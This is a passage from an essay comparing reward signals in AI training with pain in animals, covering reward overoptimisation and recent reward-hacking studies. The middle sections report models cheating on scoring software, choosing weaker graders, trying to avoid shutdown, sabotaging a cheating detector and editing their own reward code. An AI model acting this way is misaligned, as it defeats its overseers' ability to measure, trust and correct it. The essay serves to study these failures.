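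These players had a correct reward, but their training was too narrow. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the opposite case at OpenAI in 2022. A reward model is a network that predicts how much people would like an answer, and developers use its predictions as the reward for a language model. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then pushed a language model towards answers that the smaller models scored highly.

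As they pushed harder, the imitation's score kept rising, but the true score, from the large model, rose and then fell. The curve depended on the method. Let *d* measure how far the answers have moved from the original ones (the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence). If the system writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in true score is

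*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

With reinforcement learning it is

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α represents how useful the proxy is at first, and β how quickly its errors take over. With the first formula, the true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Keeping the best of about 150 answers raises the true score by 1. Keeping the best of 22,000 raises it by only 0.75, and with 24 million the whole gain is gone, although the chosen answer looks better than ever to the proxy. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation, and it is Goodhart's law with a measured curve.

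The "true" score peaked higher when the reward model was larger or trained on more judgements. The experiment's main weakness is that this score came from another network, which people might also disagree with. Nobody has drawn such a curve for pain, which would require measuring how someone's health changed as they went to greater lengths to reduce their pain.

### Reward hacking in recent models

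Reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, has moved from toy robots to commercial systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) on one set of research tasks. In one attempt at speeding up a program, it found the correct answer already computed by the scoring software and submitted that. On another set of tasks it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. The scoring method was usually visible to the model in the first set but not in the second. When METR asked the model ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time, so ignorance of what people wanted does not explain the cheating.

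Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. As a hypothetical example, suppose that on eight-hour tasks a model succeeds honestly in 40% of attempts, cheats in 30% and fails in 30%. If METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40% and the time horizon is below eight hours. If it counts cheating as success, the rate is 70%, and if it excludes those attempts, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. In both cases the time horizon is above eight hours.

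Models trained to exploit flawed scoring rules can learn other kinds of misbehavior too. Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as writing a bad poem that satisfied a crude scoring rule. The models then cheated in new ways and, when they could choose who graded them, preferred graders who knew less. One of them, GPT-4.1, also tried to avoid being shut down, although none of the examples showed this behavior.

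Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in November 2025, using programming tasks from the company's real training. They first gave a model information about ways to cheat on such tasks, for instance by ending a test early so that it reported success. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to those tasks. When asked to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

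Both failures appear in this experiment. The cheating earned full reward, so the reward was misspecified. Nobody had rewarded the sabotage, so the model had generalised to it from the cheating. In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

This result is hard to explain if a reward simply makes an action more or less likely. The rewarded actions were nearly the same in both versions, but what the model learned depended on what it had read about them. The result fits better with Turner's idea that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Brand's patients may have shown something similar with pain, since those who took the shocks as punishment for breaking rules did not learn that their hands were in danger.

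It is less clear whether such models want the reward itself. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at in increasingly serious ways, ending with one in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. This gives Turner some support, though one in 500 would be far too often for a model that millions of people use. Turner had also set aside the case of a language model that has read about reward before its training begins. Such a model might form thoughts about reward, which training could then strengthen.

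### Where pain has no counterpart

Animals learn from pain throughout their lives. A 60-year-old who burns a hand still learns from it, whereas developers usually fix a language model's weights before release and send it no reward afterwards. Byrnes considers this a large difference. A person who notices two facts that seem to conflict can work out how they fit together and build on the result from then on. GPT-3, the language model he discusses, could learn in this lasting way only during training.

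A released model is in some ways like a diabetic who has lost feeling in the feet. Such patients injure themselves even though they learned to avoid injury while they could still feel pain, which is a reason to doubt that good training makes a continuing signal unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect because an AI agent can read error messages as it works, and some developers keep training their systems after release. But an error message is only information, and the agent can ignore it as easily as Brand's patients ignored the buzzing glove.

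Animals also perceive their pain, so they can plan around it, and humans can talk about it or take a pill. Most networks do not receive their reward as an input; the training program uses it to adjust their weights. The network in the maze with two arms is an exception, because it needs information about whether its last choice was rewarded.

Pain also depends on an animal's needs, and both hunger and mortal danger can reduce it. A typical reward model gives the same answer the same score whatever the state of the system that wrote it, partly because the system has no body to keep alive. This difference comes from developers' choices, and they could change it if they had a reason to. Reinforcement learning allows rewards to depend on internal state, as they did on both hunger and thirst in the simulated animals of Singh and colleagues.

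Finally, pain is felt, whereas the mathematics of reward doesn't require a system to feel anything. Neither comparison depends on this difference, because both concern what a system learns to do. But if Branwen is right that pain has to hurt to restrain a planner, negative rewards in training might not provide the same restraint.

### Results that would favour one comparison

An experiment on rats could test whether animals plan to avoid pain or learn from it to avoid whatever led to it. Rats would first learn that a short path to food gives them a painful shock. In a different cage, under a painkiller, they would then learn that the same shock no longer hurts. Finally, still under the painkiller, they would return to the original choice, with the shock switched off so that they could learn nothing new from it. If they plan to avoid pain, they should take the short path at once. If they have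 learned to avoid the path itself, they should keep avoiding it.

In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that rats pressed a lever less often after the food it produced had been linked to illness, but that rats with much longer training kept pressing. If pain works the same way, the evolutionary comparison would describe an animal's planning fairly well, and the lifetime comparison would describe its habits.

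Researchers could collect many failures that occurred after AI systems were released and score each one with the reward function used in training. If most of the failures scored well, developers should work mainly on the reward, as the lifetime comparison suggests. If most scored badly, they should work on making training more varied and on finding out what goals their systems have acquired. The collection would have to include failures that nobody noticed at the time, because developers probably catch crude cheating more easily than a wrong goal that has not yet caused harm.

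To show that the systems contain mesa-optimisers, researchers would have to find a stored standard inside a network, change it, and see the network make competent new plans that served the changed standard. Many low-scoring failures would not be enough by themselves, since a network can run past a coin out of habit. If researchers found only separate tendencies, each traceable to the situations that had earned reward, that would favour Pope and Turner's account.
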